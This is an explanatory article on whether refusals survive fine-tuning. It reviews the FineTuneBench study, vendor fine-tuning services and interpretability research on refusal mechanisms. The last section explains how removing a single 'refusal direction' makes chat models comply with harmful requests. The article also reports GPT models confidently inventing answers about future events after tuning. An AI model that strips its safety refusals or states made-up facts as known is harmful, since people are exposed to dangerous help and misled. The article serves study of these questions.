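# Do refusals learned in instruction tuning survive further fine-tuning?

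## What are refusals, and what does a vendor's fine-tuning service do?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to give what the user asked for. Companies that sell access to language models often also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. Sometimes a model still declines to answer a new question even after the customer has trained it on that question and its answer. FineTuneBench, a November 2024 study by Stanford researchers, reported this behavior in Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

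### Two kinds of refusal

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model continues documents well but is bad at answering questions. If it is given the line "How do I get wine out of a tablecloth?", it may well produce three more questions, as if it were continuing a list of forum posts.

Instruction tuning turns the predictor into an assistant. In the narrow sense, the term means training on requests paired with good replies. Developers usually follow this with preference training, in which people or other models compare replies and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. In the wider sense, the term covers both stages. The wider sense is more useful for closed models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the vendor does not release, because outsiders cannot tell which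 stage produced which behavior.

Instruction tuning teaches models to refuse some requests. In a safety refusal, the model declines because the request counts as harmful or forbidden, such as a question about how to make a nerve agent. In a knowledge refusal, the model replies that it lacks the information to answer, for example when asked who won an election held after its training data ended.

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals may both open with an apology and "I can't", so a crude test that searches for such phrases will count them together. But a knowledge refusal is correct only while the model lacks the fact. If it survives after a customer has trained the model on that fact, the training has failed to do what the customer paid for. A safety refusal is meant to apply even when the model knows the answer, so the vendor wants it to survive a customer's training.

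So a refusal that survives fine-tuning is undesirable in one case and desirable in the other. Evidence about knowledge refusals applies to safety refusals only if both depend on the same mechanism inside the model, or at least respond to training in the same way, and either claim needs testing. Some refusals are also hard to classify. A model that declines to give the current recommended dose of a drug may lack information about the latest guideline, or it may have learned to be cautious about medical advice, and it may not be possible to tell which from the wording of the refusal.

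### Training on example pairs

The standard product of a fine-tuning service is supervised fine-tuning. The customer uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the reply the model should give. In the sample data in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the prompts ask about the weather in ten American cities, and each reply is the command the model should issue to look up the forecast. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and suggests starting with 50. Microsoft has the same minimum, but its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says ten examples are too few to make a noticeable difference and recommends hundreds or thousands.

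For each pair, the training procedure feeds the model the prompt $x$ and measures how much probability the model gives to each token of the wanted reply $y$, one token after another. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply. A low loss means that the model would have been likely to write that reply anyway. Google Cloud describes its own service in the same spirit, as adjusting the weights to minimise the difference between the model's predictions and the customer's labels.

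An invented example shows what this training does to a refusal. Suppose a company wants to train its model to answer "Who runs the Lisbon office?" with "Marta Reis", the office's new head. Before training, the model gives "Marta" a probability of 0.01 as the first token and "I" a probability of 0.90, because instruction tuning has trained it to reply "I don't have information about that". The loss on the first token is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. If training raises the probability of "Marta" to 0.90, that loss falls to about 0.1.

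A model computes a raw score for every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, minus one if it is the right token. This is −0.99 for "Marta" and +0.90 for "I". Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the score for "Marta" up and the score for "I" down almost equally hard.

Training a model to answer a prompt also trains it not to refuse, at least on that prompt, so the customer does not need to write any examples about refusing. It is therefore puzzling when the model still refuses a question from the training file, and it is natural to suspect that the training was too weak or too short.

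The training procedure cannot set the scores directly, of course. It can only change the weights $\theta$ that produce them, which it does in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Real optimisers are more elaborate, but the learning rate does the same thing in them. Each step uses a batch of examples, and one pass over the whole file is an epoch. The number of steps is roughly the number of epochs times the number of examples, divided by the batch size.

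The number of steps can differ a lot between jobs that look similar, so the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how much a service has trained a model. OpenAI's documentation shows a sample job with ten epochs and a batch size of one, which would take 100 steps on a minimal file of ten examples. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* lists defaults of two epochs and a batch size of 32 for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. With those settings, a file of 1,000 examples, a hundred times as large, would get only about 63 steps.

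More training is not always better, because OpenAI says a tuned model can improve early on and then start to memorise its dataset instead of learning anything general. The company therefore saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three so that the customer can go back to an earlier one.

Customers can also add refusals by accident. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that if 60% of the replies in the training file are "I cannot answer this", but only 5% of replies in real use should be, the tuned model will probably refuse too often. This is advice, not a measurement, but it means OpenAI expects an ordinary customer's data to change how often a model refuses. That counts against any theory that fine-tuning cannot affect refusals.

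### Training a small add-on instead of the whole model

Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. Training is expensive, and the finished model, which differs from every other customer's, also takes more computing power to serve, according to Google Cloud. The common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. A vendor can then keep one copy of the original model and attach a different adapter for each customer.

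Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the whole correction. The rank $r$ is a small number, often below 20. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and never touches $W$. When an input reaches this part of the model, $A$ condenses it to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those numbers into a correction to what $W$ would have produced. $B$ normally starts at zero, so at the first step the tuned model behaves exactly like the original.

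A 4096 by 4096 matrix $W$, a typical size in a mid-sized model, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 4, $A$ and $B$ hold 4 × 4096 = 16,384 weights each, so the adapter has 32,768 trainable weights, about 0.2% of the number in $W$. It would have 8,192 at rank 1 and 131,072, or about 0.8%, at rank 16.

An adapter with 0.2% of the weights can have much more than 0.2% of the effect, because its rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have but not how large it can be. With enough steps, or a high enough learning rate, a rank-4 adapter can produce a correction much larger than the original matrix's output on the inputs that the adapter responds to. Doubling the constant $\alpha$ also doubles the correction that the same $A$ and $B$ produce. We therefore need experiments, rather than a count of weights, to tell whether Google's mechanism was too weak to override refusals.

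Vendors vary in how openly they describe their method. Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA. Google Cloud names a LoRA adapter when it describes reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a newer product in which the customer supplies a scoring function instead of model answers. It is a little less specific about supervised fine-tuning of Gemini, saying that the model learns "additional parameters", which the service then combines with the original model. Customers choose an "adapter size", which corresponds to $r$, so the method is probably LoRA or something very close to it. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, customers can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning for models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality.

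OpenAI says that it uses the customer's data to update the model's weights, but it doesn't specify which weights. Microsoft uses LoRA to fine-tune OpenAI's models, so OpenAI may do the same on its own platform, but this is only weak evidence because the two companies run separate services.

### What customers can set, and what stays hidden

Customers can adjust a few training settings. For Gemini, these are the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Google recommends keeping the defaults for a customer's first job because it chose them by benchmarking. It adds that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and more time.

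The settings in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* are the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning rate multiplier, with no setting for adapter size. OpenAI recommends starting with the defaults, then adding one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data as closely as expected. A customer whose model still refused after fine-tuning would presumably try adding epochs first.

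| Service | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size | Adapter size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google Cloud, Google Cloud) | default depends on dataset size | multiplier, default 1 | no setting | 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 to 8 for 2.5 Pro |
| GPT models (OpenAI) | automatic or chosen | multiplier, automatic or chosen | automatic or chosen | no setting |
| GPT models on Azure (Microsoft) | automatic or chosen | multiplier, suggested range 0.02 to 0.2 | automatic (0.2% of the examples) or chosen, at most 256 | no setting |
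| Amazon Nova Lite, Micro and Pro (AWS) | 1 to 5, default 2 | 0.000001 to 0.0001, default 0.00001 | no setting | no setting |
| Claude 3 on Amazon (AWS) | 1 to 10, default 2 | multiplier 0.1 to 2, default 1 | 4 to 256, default 32 | no setting |

The learning rate column shows that customers often cannot tell what rate they are using, because they set a multiplier without knowing the number it multiplies. Google's multiplier applies to a "recommended learning rate" and Microsoft's to the rate from the model's original pre-training, but neither company gives the figure. Only Amazon lets customers set the rate itself, for its own Nova models and the Llama models it hosts.

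Google lets customers pick $r$ but does not publish $\alpha$ or which of the model's matrices get an adapter. Microsoft names the method but offers no control over the rank. As a result, two jobs with "three epochs, multiplier 1" at two vendors could change their models by very different amounts. A researcher who finds that refusals survive at one vendor and disappear at another cannot tell from the settings alone whether the difference comes from the models or the training.

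The vendor's own precautions also affect the result. For instance, when a customer pauses a job on Microsoft's service, the company completes safety evaluations before it makes that checkpoint available to deploy. How the customer runs the tuned model can matter too. Many recent models write out their reasoning, or "thinking", before they reply. Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini trains only the reply, so Google Cloud recommends turning thinking off or down to its minimum on tuned tasks. Anyone who leaves thinking on when testing for refusals is using a mode that the customer's examples didn't cover.

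### Who still offers fine-tuning

The market for tuning closed models is growing in some places and shrinking in others, and OpenAI is leaving it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

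Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. That date has come for GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists two other models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Both date from April 2025, well before the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI now recommends as replacements for much of its older range. So even before the closure, customers could not apply supervised fine-tuning to OpenAI's newer models.

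Google, by contrast, is extending fine-tuning to newer models. Its 2026 documentation uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in the sample code for supervised fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes that newer method, which is available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By December 2025, Google's published limits for supervised fine-tuning covered Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 but no longer included the Gemini 1.5 models from the Stanford study, so an outside customer probably can't repeat the original experiment exactly.

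Microsoft still sells fine-tuning, though its range of OpenAI models is ageing. In May 2026 the models on offer included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning in a private preview, and four models with public weights. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the GPT-4.1 models on 14 October. It has supported GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for longer than planned. In a post on the company's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could keep training both.

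Amazon's service, Bedrock, can fine-tune models from several companies. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, seven of Meta's Llama models and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. Bedrock has been the way to fine-tune Claude since 2024, when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced the option and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that offered it.

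Customers may no longer be able to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon. A study guide on a personal blog, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, gives the model's end-of-life date there as 10 September 2026. AWS warns that requests to a model fail after its end-of-life date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Sample code from Anthropic sets up a Bedrock fine-tuning job for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but Amazon's July list does not include that model. Amazon's list is probably the better guide because Amazon runs the service. It is therefore doubtful whether an ordinary customer can fine-tune any Claude model at the end of 2026.

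### What it means for a refusal to survive

"The model still refuses" can describe quite different results, depending on what the tester asks.

The narrowest test uses questions from the training file, word for word. A trained answer shows memorisation. If the model still refuses, the refusal has survived even on a question that fine-tuning directly trained it to answer.

A tester can also ask for the same fact in another way. The company from the earlier example might ask "Which office does Marta Reis run?", or describe a situation where the right reply depends on knowing who is in charge in Lisbon. A right answer shows generalisation. The model can easily stop refusing the trained wording but still refuse the new one, because the training examples made "I" less likely as the first token after one particular prompt, and the customer doesn't control how far that effect spreads to other prompts.

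Both tests should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses 80 out of 100 questions before training, and afterwards refuses 10 but gets only 15 right. Most of its refusals have not survived, but it has learned very little, and where it used to say "I don't know" it now mostly gives confident wrong answers. Reporting only the share of right answers would make this model look much like one that learned nothing and kept refusing.

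The test for safety refusals is different because its questions are unrelated to the customer's data. The tester gives the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compares harmful compliance, the share of requests for which the model provides the help requested. If that share rises from 2% to 3%, the refusals have survived, but if it rises to 40%, they have not, even if the customer trained only on weather questions or invoices. The tester needs the earlier figure because a model that complied with 40% of the requests from the start did not lose its refusals in fine-tuning.

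A fine-tuned model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it could repeat every trained answer but refuse the same questions when someone rewords them, and also be much more willing than before to help with a harmful request that isn't in the customer's file.

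## What did the study that found surviving refusals do?

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how well customers can teach new facts to closed models through the vendors' fine-tuning services. They were not looking for refusals. They had in mind customers such as a hospital that wants a model to know its current guidelines, or a software company whose code keeps changing. These customers could instead use retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. But retrieval gets expensive with a large collection, and models sometimes answer wrongly even with the right document in the prompt.

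The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's service, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on Google's Vertex AI platform. They used the same four datasets for all five models, so the two vendors can be compared.

### One fictional person

The refusals appeared in a dataset about fictional people. A program generated 25 people, each with a random name and six random facts. For example, Falekefud Rabajevu is a 32-year-old farmer in Wokoxiber who weighs 126 pounds, is 185 cm tall and whose favourite colour is gold.

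Each fact became one training example, so six facts about each of 25 people made 150 examples. A typical prompt is "How many pounds does Falekefud Rabajevu weigh?", and the reply is "126".

After training, the researchers asked each model four kinds of question:

- The training question, word for word, which tests memorisation.
- A reworded version, along the lines of "What is the weight of Falekefud Rabajevu in pounds?"
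- A yes/no question that depends on the fact, such as "Is Falekefud Rabajevu over 150 pounds?" The right answer is no.
- A comparison between two people, such as "Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?" Labigih weighs 129 pounds and Faqapi 195, so the answer is again no. The two weights come from separate training examples, and the model has to combine them.

Nobody has written about these people, so it is reasonable for an untuned model to refuse such questions. Before training, when the researchers asked GPT-4o for the weight of someone called Zihipel, it apologised and replied that it couldn't find any information. After training, it gave the right number, 189. So at least one of the GPT models also had refusals that it unlearned in training.

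### News, medicine and code

The news dataset also contains facts that could not have been in the models' training data. Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 Associated Press articles from September 2024, after the cutoff for all five models. GPT-4o wrote a question and a short answer for each article, then checked its own questions for quality. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-4o could already answer, which left 277. They say they used a random 50 of these, but their summary of the datasets lists 150.

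The other two datasets test whether a model can replace an old answer with a new one. The medical dataset has 125 real changes to guidelines. One concerns pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug that US regulators first approved only for adults and later for children aged six and over. The training question is about the minimum age, and the answer changes from 18 to 6. The test question is whether the drug is an option for a seven-year-old with narcolepsy.

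For the code dataset, the researchers took 200 files from scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and had a Claude model invent new names for real functions. For example, LogisticRegressionCV became CrossValidatedLogisticRegression. The training question asks for the function's name, and the test question asks for a line of code that uses it.

Before training on these two datasets, the researchers tested each model and kept only the code questions for which it gave the real, old name and the medical questions for which it did not already follow the new guideline. They then sampled 50 of the remaining questions from each dataset.

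### Training and grading

The researchers trained the models on the news and fictional people for 1, 10, 20 and 30 epochs, and on medicine and code for up to 20. They used a batch size of one and left the learning rate and Google's adapter size at their defaults, reasoning that most developers would do the same.

With 150 examples and a batch size of one, 30 epochs come to 4,500 training steps. This figure is correct for OpenAI's service, where customers can choose the batch size. It is less certain for Gemini, because Google Cloud's current guide has no such setting. If the setting was also missing in 2024, Google's service set the batch size automatically, and the Gemini models may have trained for far fewer steps.

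GPT-4o graded the answers by judging whether the tuned model's reply matched the right answer. The paper reports each model's best score at any number of epochs, so a low score means the model did badly at every stage of training.

### What the models learned

The GPT models memorised nearly everything in three of the four datasets, giving the trained answer to every news question, 91% to 100% of the questions about fictional people and 94% to 100% of the code questions. The medical questions were harder. GPT-4o mini gave the trained answer to 96% of them, GPT-4o to 72% and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 60%.

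The models did much worse when the questions changed. GPT-4o mini did best, with 98% on reworded news questions and 89% on reworded questions about fictional people. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66% and 35%, and GPT-4o got 56% and 19%. On code, the three models could recite almost all of the new names but used them correctly in only 6% to 18% of the test questions. They answered 30% to 54% of the medical cases correctly.

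Fine-tuning hardly helped with the yes/no and comparison questions. GPT-4o mini improved the most on the yes/no questions, from 38% to 45%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. On the comparison questions, all five models scored 34% to 37% before fine-tuning and 29% to 39% after.

The Gemini models failed to memorise even the training questions. On questions about fictional people, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the trained answer to 4% and Flash to 5%, or six to eight questions out of 150. A model could get a few of those right by guessing favourite colours. On news, Pro scored 0% and Flash 6%, and on code both scored 0%.

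Their scores on reworded questions were no better: 0% on news, 1% to 2% on fictional people and 0% to 2% on code.

Medicine was the exception. Pro memorised 16% of the updated guidelines and got 16% of the cases right, while Flash memorised 26% and got 22% right. (The paper's text attributes the 22% to Pro, but its full results list it under Flash.) The researchers had removed the questions each model already answered in line with the new guideline, so these scores suggest the training had at least some effect.

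The GPT models memorised their training data within 10 to 20 epochs, and their scores on changed questions kept improving up to 30 epochs. Gemini's scores stayed flat with more training.

The paper's summary gives an average of 37% for generalisation on new facts across all five models, but the results differed widely by vendor. On the reworded questions about news and fictional people, the three GPT models averaged about 60% and the two Gemini models less than 1%.

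### The refusals

Wu and colleagues devote two sentences to the refusals. They report that after fine-tuning, most of Gemini's responses on the fictional people were still refusals, of the form "There is no known person or thing called...". They had made sure the safety filters were off. These filters are separate from the model and can block its output, so with them off, the refusals likely came from the model itself.

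They then hypothesize that Gemini's fine-tuning mechanism is "insufficient for overcoming the initial instruction tuning that causes the model refusals". Instruction tuning plausibly caused refusals of this kind, but the weakness of Google's mechanism is only one possible explanation for why they survived fine-tuning.

The refusals are also less uniform than the two sentences suggest. On the yes/no questions about fictional people, untuned Gemini Pro scored 54% and Flash 61%, and after training they scored 58% and 59%. A model that refused most of these questions should not get more than half of them right. Perhaps Gemini refused to state someone's weight but guessed whether it was over 150 pounds. Or perhaps the grader accepted "There is no known person" as a match for "no". The paper does not include enough of the responses to tell.

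Wu and colleagues report refusals only for fictional people, so refusals may not have caused Gemini's failures on the other datasets. For the code dataset, the researchers had kept only questions to which the model already knew the old answer, so it had no obvious reason to refuse. It seems more likely that it scored 0% by repeating the old name.

### When refusing was the right answer

The same study found the opposite problem in the GPT models, which stopped refusing when they should have refused. The researchers moved the dates in the news questions into the future, so that nobody could know the answers. GPT-4o mini then declined to answer only 4% of the time, GPT-4o 6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%.

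GPT-4o was trained to answer that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. When the researchers changed the year in the question to 2025, which was still in the future, it again answered 103 degrees. When they kept the original date but reworded the question, it answered 93. So the model's answer depended more on the wording of the question than on the event.

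Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had responded to the original question with "Unavailable". It was then fine-tuned on a file in which every question had an answer. OpenAI warns about the opposite case, a file with too many refusals. A customer who fine-tunes a model only on questions it can answer may teach it to answer everything, including questions about things that haven't happened yet.

The paper does not report how often the untuned models refused the future questions, so we can't work out how much of this was due to fine-tuning. If the reported scores are again the best at any number of epochs, either a single epoch was enough to remove most of the refusals, or the models rarely refused these questions to begin with. The "Unavailable" response suggests the first, but it is only one example.

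Both Gemini models also did badly on the future questions, scoring 2% each. A model that kept refusing everything would have scored close to 100%, so Gemini probably gave wrong answers to most of the news questions, unless the grader failed to recognise its refusals. Either way, the surviving refusals on fictional people do not seem to reflect a general tendency to refuse unfamiliar questions.

### What the study leaves out

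The paper's most important omission is a count of the refusals. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and the paper does not break the result down by model or number of epochs. It also omits how often Gemini refused before training. Without those figures, we can't tell whether fine-tuning replaced many of the refusals with wrong answers or had almost no effect on them.

Wu and colleagues also did not vary the adapter size, though they knew Google offered the setting. This matters for their hypothesis because adapter size is one of the few ways a customer can make Google's mechanism stronger. They tried other learning rates and batch sizes on a small scale and saw no improvement, but they do not say on which models.

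No experiment tests the hypothesis directly. One test would be to train Gemini with a larger adapter or a higher learning rate and see whether the refusals decline. Another would be to check whether the training loss fell, since a model is unlikely to unlearn a refusal if the training isn't working. The paper reports accuracy for the Gemini models but not training loss.

The researchers also didn't try other kinds of training data on Gemini, because its scores were already so low. With the GPT models, they tested three alternatives to plain questions and answers on the news dataset. In the most successful, the model had to fill in the hidden part of a factual statement. The GPT models then averaged 40% on the original questions, 25% on the reworded ones and 4.7% on those with a future date, much worse than with plain questions and answers.

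Small datasets may also have worsened Gemini's results. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for the best results, but the researchers drew only 50 questions each for medicine and code. The dataset on fictional people had 150, so size is a weaker explanation for the failure there.

The study's finding is about knowledge refusals in two models, not safety refusals. None of its datasets was designed to include harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the researchers did not compare compliance with harmful requests before and after training. They mention earlier work on how fine-tuning can undo safety training, but they do not test for this.

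The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two vendors, that other settings might have given better results, and that they did not measure how far each test question departed from the original.

### Has anyone repeated it on newer models?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of FineTuneBench on Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3 models. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the Gemini API has had no model that supports fine-tuning since May 2025. But Vertex AI, which Wu and colleagues used, still offers fine-tuning for newer Gemini models, so someone could run the same datasets on one of those.

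There is some evidence that fine-tuning changes newer Gemini models. *TeachLM* (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on real teaching conversations, and both models moved closer to human tutors on all six of the study's own benchmarks. These benchmarks measure teaching style and quality, such as how a tutor asks questions. They don't measure whether the model can learn new facts or stop refusing.

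Two other studies fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 itself. In *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers picked 458 medical exam questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash had answered wrongly, so its starting score was zero. They generated teaching material for each question and trained the model on it for 50 epochs. It then got 37% of the questions right, or 44% with a method that adds prompts on how to approach the material. Because the exam is multiple choice, the model would also have got some of them right by guessing again.

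Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) came closest to a rerun in *From Style to Facts*. They trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash with LoRA to find out which kinds of facts fine-tuning can teach. Some facts were about real but obscure people, companies, animals and plants, and others were about fictional ones, such as Gotthard Dietrich, a Swiss football referee who had supposedly issued 317 yellow cards in his career.

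These models learned the facts, with the best scores above 90% when there were 20 facts and both training and testing used questions and answers. Scores differed little between real and fictional entities. Gemini could not have scored so well if it had kept replying that there was no known person called Gotthard Dietrich, so LoRA can teach Gemini 1.5 to answer questions about things it has never heard of.

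Zhao and colleagues trained their models far more heavily than Wu and colleagues did. For each set of 20 facts, Zhao and colleagues used about 777 question-and-answer examples and trained for 100 epochs. On average, each fact came up in training nearly 3,900 times, compared with at most 30 times in FineTuneBench. The examples also varied in wording, while Wu and colleagues trained on a single question for each fact.

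The form of the training data mattered a great deal too. When Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training data in proportion.

The comparison with FineTuneBench isn't exact, because two of the three researchers worked at Google Research and may have had tools that ordinary customers don't. They also didn't count refusals before or after training, so their results show that Gemini 1.5 can learn to answer such questions but not how much training it takes to stop the refusals.

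## How does a model produce a refusal?

FineTuneBench trained Gemini 1.5 on facts about fictional people, but the model still mostly replied that there was no such person. What training has to change to stop a refusal depends on what produces the refusal. Researchers have looked for the cause inside models, mostly ones with public weights, by reading and altering the numbers a model computes while producing its reply.

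A language model is a stack of layers. It holds an internal state for each token of text. Each state is a list of up to several thousand numbers, and every layer reads these lists and adds to their values. A direction is a fixed pattern of such numbers, and a state can contain a lot of it, a little or none. Researchers can add a direction to the states or remove it while the model runs. If adding it increases refusals and removing it reduces them, the direction helps to cause refusals and is not just a by-product.

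### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Knowledge refusals seem to depend on whether the model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public weights and perhaps the closest relative of Gemini whose internals outsiders can study. They tested whether the model could give facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

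They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. At the last token of a name, one direction was present almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The same two directions distinguished known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. The unknown-name direction appeared for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

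The researchers found these directions in the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, and then tested them in the chat model, which Google has trained to refuse some questions so that it makes up fewer answers. When they strengthened the unknown-name direction, the smallest chat model refused almost all of the test questions about unknown names. It also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. When they removed the direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

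An unfamiliar name also interferes with recall. When a model answers a question about a person, its later layers attend to the name and copy facts about it to the position where the reply begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name direction reduces this attention, even for known names. So fine-tuning could in principle store a fact about a person that the model still fails to recall, because the name still registers as unfamiliar.

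In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. Their example was Michael Batkin, whom the model does not know. Outside the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a text predictor. In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

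"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features (a feature is roughly a direction in the model's activations with a recognisable meaning). Features that are active in any chat switch this group on, so the model starts from "I can't answer" whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the group, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, Claude refuses the same question about Batkin because nothing in his name suppresses the group.

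When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to see an effect. They think this means they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes.

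A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which was enough to prevent the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude refused instead.

### What training on an invented name has to change

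Suppose a user asks a model how many pounds Falekefud Rabajevu, the fictional farmer from FineTuneBench, weighs. The early layers combine the pieces of the name at its last token. The name wasn't in the model's training data, so no known-name feature becomes active. The default refusal therefore remains active, the model attends little to the name when retrieving facts, and the reply begins "There is no known person".

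Training raises the probability of "126" and lowers that of the refusal's first word. One way to do this is to change the weights so that "Falekefud Rabajevu" activates the known-name features, which would cancel the default refusal and also help the model retrieve the number. Training would have to do this separately for each of the 25 people in the dataset, though all six facts about a person would help. The tuned model would still refuse questions about other people it doesn't know. But it might well start inventing things about Rabajevu that it was never taught, such as his shoe size, for the same reason that Claude invented a paper for Karpathy.

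Fine-tuning could instead weaken the default for all names. This single change would reduce the loss on all 150 examples, because each one trains the model to answer a question about an unfamiliar person. The side effects would be much wider, since the model would also answer questions about unfamiliar people who weren't in the file and would have to make up the answers. The GPT models in FineTuneBench, which answered nearly all questions about future events, look more like this case, although those questions involved unknowable events rather than unfamiliar names.

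Real training may mix the two. It may also link the exact wording of the training question to "126" so strongly that the answer outweighs a refusal that is still active. Rewording the question would then bring the refusal back.

A tester could separate these possibilities by asking the tuned model about invented people who were not in the training file. If it refused, training had probably made the trained names familiar or linked them to fixed answers. If it made up answers, training had weakened the default. FineTuneBench did not include this test, but the refusals that survived in Gemini suggest none of these changes was large.

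### The refusal direction

Safety refusals need a different trigger, because the model could often answer the request it refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this trigger in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights each.

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its internal states at the tokens just after the instruction. These are fixed tokens that close the user's message and open the reply, so by then the model has processed the whole request. For each layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

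$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x$$

where $x$ is the internal state on one instruction. Suppose that a state had only three numbers, and that the averages were (4, 1, 7) on harmful instructions and (1, 1, 6) on harmless ones. The difference would be (3, 0, 1). Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, such as the fact that they are all instructions in English. Each layer and position gives its own candidate, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions.

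Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. After the direction was removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing them. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal in these models.

If refusals depend so heavily on one direction, further training could remove them just by weakening that signal or the model's response to it, without erasing anything the model knows about bombs or poisons. That makes safety refusals look fragile, but we can't infer from this whether a customer's training on invoices or weather reports would affect the signal.

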